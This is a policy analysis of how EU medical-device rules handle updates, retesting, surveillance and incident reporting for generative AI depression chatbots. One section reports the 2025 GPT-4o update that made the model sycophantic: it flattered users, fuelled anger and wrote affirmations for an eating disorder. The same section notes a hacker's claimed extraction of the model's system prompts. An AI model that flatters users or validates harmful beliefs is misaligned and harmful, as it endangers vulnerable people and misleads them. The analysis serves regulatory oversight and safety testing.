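The examples on the left count as minor only if they do not worsen the balance of benefits and risks.

Two of the guidance's examples fit language models badly. It lists new interface languages among changes of appearance, but a chatbot delivers therapy through language, and a Polish version may handle crises worse than an English one. Under the guidance, a new supplier for a component also generally doesn't count as a design change if the component's specifications stay the same. But two base models could meet the same written specification and still respond very differently to a suicidal user.

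The guidance is ambiguous even about algorithms. Its text refers to algorithm changes that may alter diagnosis or therapy, while the only test in its flowchart is whether an algorithm has changed. Under the flowchart, any retraining of the base model would probably count as a significant change.

Annex VI of the MDR, as quoted in Johner Institute's *Design Change*, also requires a new device identifier when a modification changes the software's original performance, safety or intended use. Its examples include new or modified algorithms. Outsiders could see from a new identifier that the app had changed, but not whether it had become safer.

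### The update that made ChatGPT sycophantic

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

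OpenAI had combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One change rewarded the model for the kind of reply users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

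Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Its usual safety checks also include questions about suicide and health. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company decided to launch. It didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it later concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch."

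A notified body could have made the same mistake. If a therapy app's developer had submitted this update for approval, the file would have contained favourable results from several kinds of test. Only an assessor who asked whether the chatbot agreed with harmful beliefs would have had a good chance of finding the fault.

The repair shows how much a few lines of instructions can matter. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the system prompt that night. It says this change reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model. A hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal. According to Fortune (2025), he identified differences that could have contributed to the flattery. OpenAI's explanation focuses on the training.

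### Controlling a component that someone else built

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, has rules for components of "unknown provenance", the label Prof. Valmed's manufacturer gave to its OpenAI model. How much work the standard requires depends on the harm a failure could cause, and the highest class covers possible death or serious injury. For a component in that class, the developer must:

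- record its name, supplier and exact version
- specify what it has to do and how well
- review the supplier's published list of known faults, if there is one
- analyse whether a change could create new risks, and repeat the relevant tests.

These rules work well for a database program, whose faults can usually be described and corrected. Suppliers of language models publish test results, but they could not list every message that a model will mishandle. A developer can instead set requirements for the base model's measured behaviour, such as a maximum failure rate in a defined set of crisis conversations.

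To record an exact version, the developer has to pin it, which means requesting one dated release from the supplier instead of whichever is newest. Pinning prevents most unannounced changes and lets the developer test a replacement before switching. An app pinned to an earlier release of GPT-4o should not have received the sycophantic update.

A developer can pin an app to one model release, but suppliers eventually retire old releases, often well within the life of a five-year certificate, and the developer must then move to a model that behaves differently. The supplier might also change a filter or another part of the service around the pinned model, and changes to the app's own instructions or memory can alter its replies. A pinned model also keeps any faults that newer releases have corrected.

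A developer can avoid the forced retirement of its model by running one with downloadable parameters on its own servers. It would then have to maintain those servers and might have to accept a weaker model. A good safety layer can partly compensate for the weaker model, as Sword Health's did for Qwen3.5-27B, which developers can run themselves.

### Four updates to the fictional chatbot

Suppose the developer plans four updates in the year after certification. The guidance for older devices suggests how a notified body might classify them:

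| Update | Probable classification | Evidence it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording an instruction | Depends on its effect | Crisis tests, and possibly the trial |
| Replacing the base model | Significant, as a major change to a component | Crisis tests and the trial |
| Adding memory across sessions | Significant, if it may change the therapy | Tests of single sessions and the trial |
| Offering the app to teenagers | Significant, as a new patient population | Trial in adults, risk analysis and instructions |

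Edits to the chatbot's instructions are the hardest changes to classify. Adding "be more supportive" could make the chatbot agree with a user's belief that nobody would miss them, even though the edit looks as harmless as "use shorter sentences." In K-Bench, therapeutic instructions improved some models' handling of risk and worsened others', so the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The developer should test every edit and treat it as significant if it concerns therapy or crises, or if the test results get worse.

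The base model writes every reply, so replacing it can alter the therapy throughout the app, although the developer might argue that it has only changed supplier. Even a better model needs new tests, because it can perform better on average but worse in a crisis.

Memory would let the chatbot refer to last week's exercise or detect that a user's mood is getting worse. It could also carry a mistaken belief from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Testing memory requires several sessions with each simulated user.

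Extending the app to teenagers may require no new code, only a different age limit in the app store, but the change would still count as significant under the guidance. A trial in adults doesn't show that the app relieves depression in a 15-year-old, and the developer would also have to consider parents, schools and different signs of danger. Narrowing the target group is normally not significant, so the developer could exclude some users without the same review.

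### Plans agreed in advance

A predetermined change control plan allows a manufacturer to get approval for a type of change before making it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects a plan for an AI-enabled device to have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan doesn't need a new application for each change, though a change outside the plan may need one.

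In 2023, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators agreed on principles for these plans. They recommended keeping plans focused and bounded, basing them on evidence and risk, being open with users, and monitoring the device throughout its life. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since adopted the concept in a guideline, according to RAPS.

For the fictional chatbot, a useful plan might allow the developer to reword instructions about tone or move to the next release of the same base model. It would specify the tests, the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions for returning to the previous version. A plan allowing "any improvement to the model" would be too vague to assess. Even "the next release" is difficult to assess because the notified body cannot examine a model that its supplier has not yet built, so it would be approving the tests more than the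 change itself.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025), part of the reform still under negotiation, would introduce these plans into the MDR. Notified bodies would have to distinguish changes that need no report, those that need a report but no approval, and those that need approval. Where appropriate, they would also agree on a plan under which the manufacturer could make changes "without prior information". The clause doesn't specify what a plan must contain or who must run its tests.

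MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, strongly supports a clearer distinction between changes that must involve the notified body beforehand and those that don't. The law firm Bristows wonders whether the Commission included the plans with future rules for AI devices in mind. The relief might come slowly because, as Baker McKenzie points out, notified bodies would first have to revise their procedures and contracts.

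The proposal would also reduce the checks that might reveal a badly chosen plan. A company with a good record could have audits every two years instead of every year, and notified bodies would make unannounced visits only if there were concerns or an authority requested one. The European Commission would remove the five-year limit on certificates and replace renewals with periodic reviews. The contents of the plan would therefore matter a great deal, because a developer with a broad plan could change its base model and, if nothing alarming happened, the notified body might not examine the change for almost two years.

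The AI Act separately requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system (Article 43(4)). For systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Most therapy chatbots don't continue to learn, because their parameters stay fixed between updates. However, the Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment, so planned updates to these chatbots may be exempt too. Approval under the AI Act would not by itself remove the duty to report a change under the MDR.

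### How many conversations a retest needs

A retest can check whether an update has made crisis handling worse. Suppose the certified version fails in 2% of simulated crises and the notified body wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point. Statisticians call such a retest a non-inferiority test because the new version doesn't have to be better than the certified one.

The notified body has to choose two error rates. It might accept a 2.5% risk of passing a version whose failure rate has really risen to 3%. It might also want 90% power, meaning that a version with an unchanged rate has a 90% chance of passing. The number of independent conversations needed for each version is approximately:

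*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the present failure rate, *d* is the largest acceptable increase, and 1.96 and 1.28 are the bell-curve values for the two error rates. With *p* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.01, the result is about 4,100 conversations per version, or 8,200 in total.

The developer then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two failure rates. The update passes if the whole interval lies below one percentage point. If the old version failed 82 times in 4,100 conversations, the new one could fail up to 97 times and still pass.

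The margin matters more than anything else in the formula:

| Present failure rate | Largest acceptable rise | Conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 4,100 |
| 2% | 0.5 percentage points | 16,500 |
| 12% | 1 percentage point | 22,200 |

A margin of one point is fairly generous for a suicidal crisis, because a rise from 2% to 3% would mean 50% more failures. The failure rate in the last row is close to the rate that remained with Sword Health's safety layer. That row needs more conversations because chance causes larger variations when failures are more common.

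Running each simulated user three times would increase the total to about 10,250 conversations per version, given the correlation of 0.75 that Weilnhammer and colleagues found. Testing both versions with the same set of varied users can reduce the total. If half of each version's failures occurred with users whom the other version also failed, about 2,100 users would be enough, each talking once to each version.

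Most of this work can be automated. If a language model scored the 8,200 conversations, found all the failures and wrongly flagged 1% of the good conversations, clinicians would read about 240. At the rate paid to the doctors in Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests, their reading would cost roughly $20,000, not counting any random checks of the unflagged conversations. That is affordable for a new base model but expensive to repeat for every edit to an instruction.

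Small deteriorations can also accumulate. An update that raised the failure rate by 0.3 percentage points would have a better than even chance of passing. Five such updates, each compared only with the version before it, could take the rate from 2% to 3.5%. The developer should compare every new version with the one the notified body originally certified, and keep that version's test conversations so that a later judge can score them again even after the supplier has retired the model.

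A passed retest shows only that the app has probably not become much worse, so it would not justify the claim "always improving". Showing an improvement requires a different test. If an update halved the failure rate from 2% to 1%, the developer would need about 3,100 conversations per version to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

### What simulated crises cannot show

The retest doesn't measure whether the app still relieves depression. A new model could respond correctly to every suicidal user but give dull advice that people stop reading after a week. To compare the benefit of two versions, the developer would need to give real patients the same depression questionnaire as in the original trial.

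Suppose PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of six points and the developer wants to rule out a loss of one point, half of Kai's advantage over the waitlist. With the same error rates, about 760 people would have to complete the trial on each version, so the developer would need to recruit more than 2,000 if a quarter dropped out. Each would have to use the app for eight weeks. A popular app could recruit that many people, but its model supplier might release another model before the trial ended.

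Requiring such a trial for every update would be unreasonable. Small changes that leave the exercises, session length and style of replies much the same probably preserve most of the benefit. This is harder to assume when the developer replaces the base model, which affects all three. The notified body could approve the new model on safety grounds but require the developer to collect controlled evidence of benefit afterwards. Until that evidence is available, advertisements should make clear that the trial tested an earlier version.

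A retest can also miss a new kind of failure. OpenAI's tests didn't catch sycophancy because none of them measured it, and more conversations of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Clinicians should therefore hold some unscripted conversations with each major new version, and someone should have the authority to delay its release if the clinicians notice a problem that the scores don't reflect.

### When to re-assess, and who should test

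The effort should depend on which evidence a change puts in doubt. These triggers would be reasonable for the fictional chatbot:

| Trigger | Check | Who runs it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor edit unrelated to therapy or crises | Short, fixed set of conversations | Developer | Immediately, if results are stable |
| New base model, memory, safety filter or therapy instructions | Full retest and unscripted sessions with clinicians | Independent laboratory | After approval |
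| New language | Full retest in that language | Independent laboratory | After approval |
| New age group, condition or severity | Full retest and clinical evidence for that group | Laboratory and clinical researchers | After approval |
| Unannounced change by the supplier | Full retest | Independent laboratory | Return to a tested version, or suspend the affected functions |
| A year of minor edits | Full comparison with the certified version | Independent laboratory | The app stays on sale during the test |

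The developer could detect an unannounced change by sending the model the same test messages every day and looking for unusual shifts in the scores. The yearly comparison would catch minor edits that are harmless separately but harmful together, as the edits to GPT-4o were.

The developer can test minor edits itself because it knows the app best and such tests are needed often. It is less suited to testing larger changes because it has too much interest in releasing them quickly. OpenAI, for example, launched a new version despite warnings from its own expert testers, partly because users liked it. An outside laboratory could test larger changes instead and send its results directly to the notified body, which would decide whether the certificate still applied. The base model's supplier would be a poor substitute for the laboratory because it normally can't test the finished app with its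 memory and safety filter.

Developers could object that this delays improvements, including safer models. This objection has some force if approval takes months, because users stay on the worse version in the meantime. But a laboratory with cases ready could probably run the conversations in days, and the notified body could prioritize changes that correct a known danger.

In an emergency, the developer should be able to return to the last certified version at once and inform the notified body afterwards. MDCG 2020-3 supports this by analogy, since it treats a correction that restores the original specification as non-significant. An emergency edit to the instructions is riskier because it creates a version that nobody has assessed. The developer could use such an edit for a few days to protect users, as OpenAI did overnight, while the developer restored the old version or the laboratory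 tested the new one.

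## What is checked after the app is on sale

An update is one reason for someone to look at a certified therapy app again. The MDR also requires checks at fixed intervals and after accidents, even if the developer has changed nothing:

| Check | Class IIa | Class IIb | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic safety update report | At least every two years | At least every year | Developer |
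| Surveillance audit | At least every 12 months | At least every 12 months | Notified body |
| Unannounced audit | At least every five years | At least every five years | Notified body |
| Renewal of the certificate | At least every five years | At least every five years | Notified body |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Developer |

### The developer's own surveillance

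Before the app goes on sale, the developer must write a post-market surveillance plan. Under Annex III of the MDR, the plan covers complaints, incidents, side effects, scientific literature and public information about similar products. It must also set thresholds at which the developer will reconsider whether the app's benefits outweigh its risks. For the fictional depression chatbot, one threshold might be a 20% rise in conversations that the safety filter flags.

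Annex III does not specifically require anyone to read conversations. A careful developer would have clinicians read a random sample, but rare failures are hard to find this way. In the fictional developer's risk analysis, the app misses ten disclosures of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in every month's 100,000 conversations. Clinicians who read 1,000 random conversations a month would find one about every ten months. They would find more by focusing on conversations flagged by a second, more sensitive filter.

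The plan normally also includes clinical follow-up. The developer could ask users to complete the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire every month, but people who feel worse may stop using the app and never answer. Average scores among the remaining users could then improve even if the app did nothing.

The periodic safety update report summarises these data, the developer's conclusions about benefits and risks, and any corrective action. It also gives sales figures and an estimate of who uses the device. Under Article 86 of the EU regulation, the developer of a class IIa or IIb therapy app makes the report available to the notified body, but national competent authorities receive it only on request. An authority might therefore never see the report unless it already had a reason to ask.

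During the yearly audit, the notified body checks whether the company follows its surveillance plan. Auditors can compare the complaints the company received with the incidents it reported, which could reveal that it is ignoring complaints. They can't discover an incident that nobody told the company about.

Unannounced audits are much rarer. If the developer releases a new version every month, a single one during a five-year certificate would coincide with one of about 60 versions. At renewal, the notified body reviews the changes since certification, the surveillance data and any new scientific findings.

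### A suicide attempt after a conversation

Suppose a user of the fictional chatbot writes that everyone will soon be better off. The chatbot suggests an exercise about negative thoughts. An hour later the user takes an overdose, and a neighbour calls an ambulance.

The hospital is the first institution to learn of the attempt. Its staff may not ask about apps, or may not realise that an app the user mentions is a medical device. Article 87 of the MDR, reproduced in Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 87*, requires member states to encourage and enable clinicians, users and patients to report suspected serious incidents to the competent authority. The authority must then inform the manufacturer, which has to report the incident itself or explain why it does not qualify, and the authority can reject that explanation.

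The developer might also learn of the attempt through a complaint from the family, or the user might return a week later and tell the chatbot. The deadline starts when the company becomes "aware" of an incident, and it is unclear whether that has happened when only its software has received the message. A developer could settle this by having a person read every conversation in which a user mentions a recent attempt.

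#### Who holds the transcript

The conversation is normally stored on the developer's servers, and the supplier of the base model may keep a copy for a limited time. The hospital, the notified body and the competent authority have no copy unless someone gives them one. The authority can demand documents from the developer for its investigation, but a developer that deletes conversations after a few weeks to protect users' privacy may no longer have the relevant one.

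The user can request a copy of their data under EU data protection law. If the user has died, that law no longer protects their data, and the family's access depends on national rules and perhaps on whether the family can unlock the phone.

Investigators need both the transcript and the version of the app that produced it. Under Article 89, a manufacturer must tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the device and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer should therefore save the system prompt, filter settings, stored memories and model version before correcting anything. Investigators could then send the user's messages to the same version 100 times. If the app failed to detect the danger in 60 runs, it had a serious fault, whereas a single failure would suggest an unlucky reply.

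#### Whether the app caused it

The developer is the first to judge whether the app caused an incident, and the legal threshold for reporting is low. The developer must report a serious incident if a causal link to the app is established or "reasonably possible". Serious incidents include those that indirectly led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. A developer that is unsure must still report within the deadline.

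A developer must report an event only if it counts as an incident, which means a malfunction, a decline in the device's performance, a use error caused by its design, inadequate information or an undesirable side effect. If the developer promised that the app would recognise a crisis, missing one is plainly a failure of performance. A developer that promised only to relieve depression could argue that the chatbot worked as designed and that the illness led to the suicide attempt. This argument would be weak if the risk analysis listed a safety filter as a control and the filter had failed. Still, a developer that claims less has more room to decide that it has nothing to report.

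The developer has two days to report a serious public health threat, ten to report a death or an "unanticipated" serious deterioration in health, and 15 to report any other serious incident. If the user survived, the developer could argue that it had anticipated the harm in its risk analysis and so had 15 days rather than ten.

After reporting an incident, the developer investigates it and the competent authority evaluates it, if possible together with the developer. If a user overdosed after talking to the app, the developer and the authority can establish whether the user disclosed the danger and whether the app's reply was adequate, but they can't know whether a crisis number would have prevented the overdose. A single case may therefore justify correcting the app without showing that the app caused the overdose.

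With a larger number of cases, the developer could detect a rise in suicide attempts, provided it hears about enough of them. Suppose 50,000 people with depression use the app during a year, and 1% of them would attempt suicide even without it. If the app raised the number of attempts from 500 to 600 and the developer knew of them all, it could almost certainly distinguish the increase from chance. If the developer heard of only one attempt in 20, it would expect 25 reports in a normal year and would need about 35 before the number looked unusual. If the app raised attempts to 600, the developer would have only about a 20% chance of receiving 35 or more reports. These calculations assume that the developer knows the normal rate exactly, which in practice it would not.

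#### Where the report gets lost

The attempt could fail to reach any authority in several ways:

- The hospital does not connect it with the app.
- The user never opens the app again, and the family does not know about it.
- The user tells the chatbot, but no employee reads the conversation.
- The developer decides that a causal relationship is not reasonably possible.
- The developer sells the app as a wellness product, so the MDR's duty to report does not apply.

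A low number of reported incidents is weak evidence that a therapy app is safe. An inadequate reply leaves only text on a server, unlike a failed pacemaker, which a surgeon can return to the manufacturer. The person most likely to recognise the reply's importance may also be too ill to report it.

### Fewer scheduled checks under the proposed reform

The European Commission's proposal to amend the MDR, COM(2025) 1023, would make most of these checks less frequent. Certificates would expire only if the notified body had a justified reason to set an expiry date. The preamble gives the example of a manufacturer that must collect more clinical data after certification, which could easily apply to the maker of the first generative therapy chatbot. For other products, periodic reviews would replace renewal. These reviews would have to suit the risk class and take account of changes in the state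 of the art, but the proposal doesn't set how often they must happen. Baker McKenzie suggests that notified bodies could combine them with the yearly audit and conduct them remotely.

Notified bodies would audit companies without safety problems only every two years and end routine unannounced visits. They could also replace on-site audits with remote ones. After certification, they would no longer examine further samples of technical documentation routinely, but only if surveillance data raised concerns.

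Developers of class IIb apps would update their safety report in the first year and then every two years, while developers of class IIa apps would update it "when necessary". Developers would no longer have to inform the authorities of every corrective measure their surveillance led to, though an authority could ask. They would still have to report formal safety corrections to devices already on the market.

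The ordinary deadline for reporting serious incidents would rise from 15 to 30 days. According to the Commission's summary, the longer period would apply only to incidents unrelated to public health threats, death or serious deterioration of health. The proposed article is less clear, because it keeps the current ten-day rule, which covers deterioration only if it was unanticipated. The developer in the example above could therefore argue that it had 30 days to report an overdose that the user survived. During that time, the same version of the chatbot could have about 100,000 more conversations.

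#### Capacity or independence

The Commission estimates that simplifying this regulation and the parallel one on diagnostic tests would together save more than €3 billion a year. MedTech Europe (2026) argues that the reform keeps the core of current oversight but lets notified bodies direct it according to risk, a company's record and signals from the market. The reform could also save assessors considerable time. If notified bodies have issued about 18,000 certificates and each lasts five years, they will eventually have to process roughly 3,600 renewals a year. They could spend some of the time saved on unfamiliar products such as therapy chatbots.

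The TÜV-Verband opposes much of this. Lobbyregister's *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists keeping recertification as one of the association's aims. The association also objected in the notified bodies' open letter, reported by ZWP online (2026), that the Commission would largely abolish unannounced audits and reduce other controls. When the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, the TÜV-Verband again warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

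Losing the five-year renewal might not matter much for a therapy app, because five years is already too long to wait before examining a product that changes every month. The proposal would allow, but not require, a yearly review with new test conversations.

The end of routine unannounced audits is a greater loss. Risk-based oversight depends on signals that something is wrong, and the suicide attempt shows that a therapy app's most serious failures could easily produce none. Notified bodies may not receive the signals that do exist. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, a trade group has asked for notified bodies to have access to the EU's device database so that they can carry out the risk-based oversight in the proposal.

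### What outsiders can see

That database, EUDAMED, consists of six connected modules and a public website, according to the European Commission. Four of the modules became mandatory on 28 May 2026, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), an announcement by the Austrian regulator BASG. They cover companies, devices, notified bodies with their certificates, and market surveillance.

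The public can use EUDAMED to see which devices are on the EU market, as MedTech Europe's *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone* notes. EUDAMED should show the fictional chatbot's manufacturer, risk class, device identifier, notified body and certificate. The MDR also makes refused, suspended and withdrawn certificates public, along with any restrictions.

An app may have a certificate even if it doesn't appear in EUDAMED. The Irish regulator HPRA's *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026) mentions transition periods for some of the information. According to DNV's *EUDAMED mandatory use*, some details of a device also become visible only after the notified body uploads the device's certificate.

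The public can't see the market surveillance module, which authorities use to coordinate their work. The module for incidents and safety reports was still in development when the Commission set the May deadline, according to Osborne Clarke. Even once it is in use, the public will not have the same access as the authorities.

#### The missing summary

Article 32 of the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so a therapy chatbot in class IIa or IIb does not need one. The summary describes the device's intended purpose, the clinical evidence, the remaining risks and the alternative treatments. The developer of an app that measures the severity of depression and chooses the therapy would probably have to publish one, which gives developers another reason to claim less about what their apps do.

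The Commission's proposal would limit the summaries to devices whose technical documentation a notified body must systematically assess, because writing and updating them is costly. Most therapy chatbots would therefore remain exempt. Cost is a reasonable objection for a company with hundreds of simple products, but less so for a company with one chatbot, which has already written a clinical evaluation and could summarise it in a few pages.

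#### Checking a certified claim from public material

A researcher who wanted to check the fictional chatbot's claims would find only part of the necessary evidence:

| Question | Public source | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the app have a certificate? | EUDAMED | Yes, once the entry is complete |
| Which purpose did the notified body accept? | Certificate and instructions | Clear for class IIb, possibly missing from a class IIa certificate |
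| Did symptoms fall more than in a comparison group? | Journal article or trial registry | Only if the developer published the results |
| How many simulated crises did the app miss? | None required | Unknown |
| How many incidents have there been since launch? | None at present | Unknown |
| Is this the version that the notified body assessed? | Device identifier | Uncertain, because not every update needs a new one |

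The claim about symptoms is easier to check. If the developer ran its trial as a formal clinical investigation to obtain the CE marking, Article 77 of the MDR requires the report to be made public through EUDAMED by the time the device goes on sale. This rule may not cover a trial run for another purpose. EUDAMED's module for clinical investigations was also still in development when Osborne Clarke described the system.

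The researcher could test the crisis claim by holding test conversations with the app. But if the app failed, they could not tell whether the notified body had overlooked the problem, accepted it as a remaining risk or assessed a different version. They could request documents from a competent authority, but Article 109 protects commercially confidential information, so the most useful pages might be withheld.

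The proposal would help a little by requiring online sellers to provide the instructions for use and essential information that identifies the device, so a researcher or patient could read the app's stated limits before downloading it.

### What the authorities can do

Under Article 93 of the MDR, competent authorities check devices on the market and may examine documents, including unpublished ones, and test samples. An official could download a therapy app without telling the developer and test it with a set of simulated crises. Authorities can also inspect a company or its suppliers, without notice if necessary.

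If an authority finds an unacceptable risk, it must require the developer to correct the app, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the authority has to impose such measures itself, it notifies the other member states and the Commission. If nobody objects within two months, the measures count as justified, and the other member states must take corresponding action. An authority can also take provisional measures against a potential risk before completing the full procedure.

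For less dangerous violations, such as a misleading claim on an app-store page, the authority gives the developer a reasonable period to correct the problem. It restricts or withdraws the product only if the developer does nothing.

An app is easier to stop than an implant because its developer can switch off the servers that generate the replies. But a sudden shutdown could harm people who depend on the chatbot. It would often be safer to first block new users, disable the faulty function and show existing users where else to find help. The authority could still order a complete shutdown if the chatbot was encouraging people to harm themselves.

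The proposed reform would strengthen some of these powers. Authorities could demand documents from notified bodies as well as companies, and member states would have to give the authorities adequate staff, money and technical resources. Under a revised Article 55, the Commission or the Medical Device Coordination Group could ask expert laboratories to test any device that raised reasonable concerns, if the laboratories were designated for that kind of device. This could provide the independent test conversations that certification lacks, but only after a device had raised concerns.

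Public enforcement cases give little indication of how authorities would treat a therapy chatbot. Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the UK itself, so that case is not an example of a regulator using its powers. The best-known European action against a chatbot that people use for emotional support was by Italy's data protection authority, not a device regulator. In February 2023, it ordered the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It later fined the company €5 million. Device regulators may have acted against other apps without publicity, since they can settle a case by asking a developer to change its product or description, and the public cannot access the EUDAMED module for their work.

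## Other bodies that test the same claims

A notified body decides whether a therapy app meets the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Other organisations assess similar products to answer different questions, such as whether health insurers should pay for them. Some schemes also cover wellness apps, which notified bodies do not assess.

| Scheme | Who examines the app | Main question | Who pays for the examination | What the public can see |
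|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's register of prescription apps | A federal agency | Does it improve patients' care? | The developer, through official fees | The register, with information about studies |
| NICE assessments in England | Academic reviewers and a committee | Should the health service use it? | Taxpayers | The review and the committee's reasons |
| AI in Mental Health Airlock in the UK | Regulators, developers and other experts | How should regulators evaluate such apps? | Wellcome, a charitable foundation | No results yet |
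| FDA review in the United States | A federal agency | Is it safe and effective enough to sell? | The developer and taxpayers | A summary of most authorisations |
| ISO/TS 82304-2 label | An assessment organisation | Is the app of good quality? | Usually the developer | A label with scores |
| European Health Data Space label | The developer | Can it exchange health data properly? | The developer | A label and a database entry |

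### Germany's register of prescription apps

Since 2020, German doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe certain health apps, called DiGA, and statutory health insurers pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) keeps the register of these apps. An app needs a CE marking before it can be listed. BfArM has three months to examine the app's data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and the evidence that it improves patients' care.

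The improvement can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or help with managing an illness, such as reminders to take medicine. To prove a medical benefit, the developer needs a study with a comparison group. A developer without enough proof can apply for a provisional listing if the app is in class I or IIa. The listing normally lasts 12 months, and by law no more than 24, and insurers pay for the app during that time. The fictional depression chatbot could therefore earn money during its trial if it were in class IIa, but in class IIb it would need the results first.

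The latest official figures come from GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of the statutory health insurers. By 31 December 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps, 35 of them for mental health, a category that includes insomnia and smoking. Combining the association's lists by status and by illness gives this result:

| Status at the end of 2025 | Mental health apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 10 | 4 |
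| Provisional at first, now permanent | 18 | 16 |
| Still provisional | 4 | 6 |
| Removed without proof of benefit | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 35 | 39 |

Twenty-eight mental health apps had a permanent listing and four had a provisional one. The three apps that BfArM removed were MindDoc and Selfapy's courses for panic disorder and chronic pain. Insurers can't reclaim the €840,000 or so that they spent on these three in their first year on the register. The register still contained 58 apps of all kinds. The Berlin psychotherapists' chamber gave a figure of 78 for February 2026, which probably includes apps that BfArM had removed.

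#### What the figures reveal about the CE marking

All 35 mental health apps had a CE marking, but only ten entered the register with proof of benefit that satisfied BfArM. The developers of the other 25 could legally sell them as medical devices while still collecting that proof. Of the 21 that had completed the provisional stage, three failed (14%), and the failure rate would rise to 28% if all four remaining apps also failed. Among apps for other illnesses, 13 of 29 failed.

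A CE marking therefore doesn't show a benefit by BfArM's standard. Most of the certified mental health apps that finished the provisional stage passed, so the figures don't suggest that most certified mental health apps are useless.

The failure rate for all certified apps could be much higher than 14%. Developers choose whether to apply, and those with weak evidence have good reason not to. The figures also leave out developers whose applications BfArM rejected or who withdrew before a listing. But an app that lost its listing may still work. Its trial may have been too small, or the company may have run out of money. Nine DiGA manufacturers had reported insolvency by the end of 2025.

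The register is also an imperfect test of notified bodies. Many of the older apps entered it as class I devices under the previous directive, so their manufacturers had certified them without a notified body. Most of the mental health apps are structured courses with prewritten content, so their success is weak evidence that a generative chatbot would pass.

#### What a permanent listing leaves open

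*DiGA-Report 2025* (Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, 2026), from an association of app manufacturers, cites an analysis showing that developers of permanently listed apps consistently submitted randomised trials. That is much stronger evidence than most therapy apps have. But BfArM doesn't state how large an app's benefit is, and developers, unlike makers of new drugs, don't have to show an added benefit over the best existing treatment. About one in five of the 34 apps that moved from a provisional to a permanent listing did so with a narrower scope, so the process can limit a claim as well as accept or reject it.

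BfArM generally accepts the CE marking as sufficient proof of safety. The German procedure therefore independently reviews the claim that the fictional chatbot relieves depression, but adds little scrutiny of whether it recognises a suicidal crisis. If a notified body had accepted an easy crisis test, BfArM would probably not repeat the test.

Removing an app can also take a long time. BfArM removed the migraine app sinCephalea after two years because it saw no proof of benefit, but a court ordered the app back onto the register while the developer challenged the decision. Insurers had to keep paying the developer's price of €690, even after the company entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025. The app left the register in January 2026, and insurers may lose more than €10 million.

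The insurers want to abolish provisional listings, and they object that some developers advertise "clinically confirmed" effectiveness while BfArM is still waiting for proof. The insurers pay for the apps, so they have a financial interest. BVMed, an association of medical technology companies, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and argues that the requirements are sometimes opaque or very high. Both explanations could be true of different apps, and the number of removals isn't enough to tell them apart.

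A 2025 draft ordinance would also require developers, from April 2027, to report regularly to BfArM how often and how long patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. The register would include the results. Insurers and manufacturers both criticise the plan as bureaucratic. For a chatbot that changes every month, such data could reveal a sudden drop in use or satisfaction after an update. But without a comparison group, they could not show whether the app still relieved depression.

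### NICE and the choice of treatment

In England, NICE assesses whether the health service should use a product. In 2023, it recommended three digital therapies for adults with depression: Beating the Blues, Deprexis and Space from Depression. It used an early value assessment, which is a quick review of promising products that need more evidence. NICE allowed talking therapy services to offer the three therapies while that evidence was collected. An academic group reviews the research for such an assessment, and NICE publishes the review with its committee's reasoning.

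Deprexis also has a permanent listing in Germany, so two public bodies have examined the same program and found enough evidence to support its use. Neither body relies on the developer for business, so their agreement is more informative than a second opinion from a consultant the developer hired. However, NICE recommended the three programs for use with support from a trained practitioner, so its recommendation is weak evidence about a chatbot that people use alone.

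NICE could also fill a gap that the MDR leaves by design, because it compares a product with the care patients would otherwise receive. If an app worked no better than a workbook, a NICE committee would have reason to ask why the health service should pay more for it.

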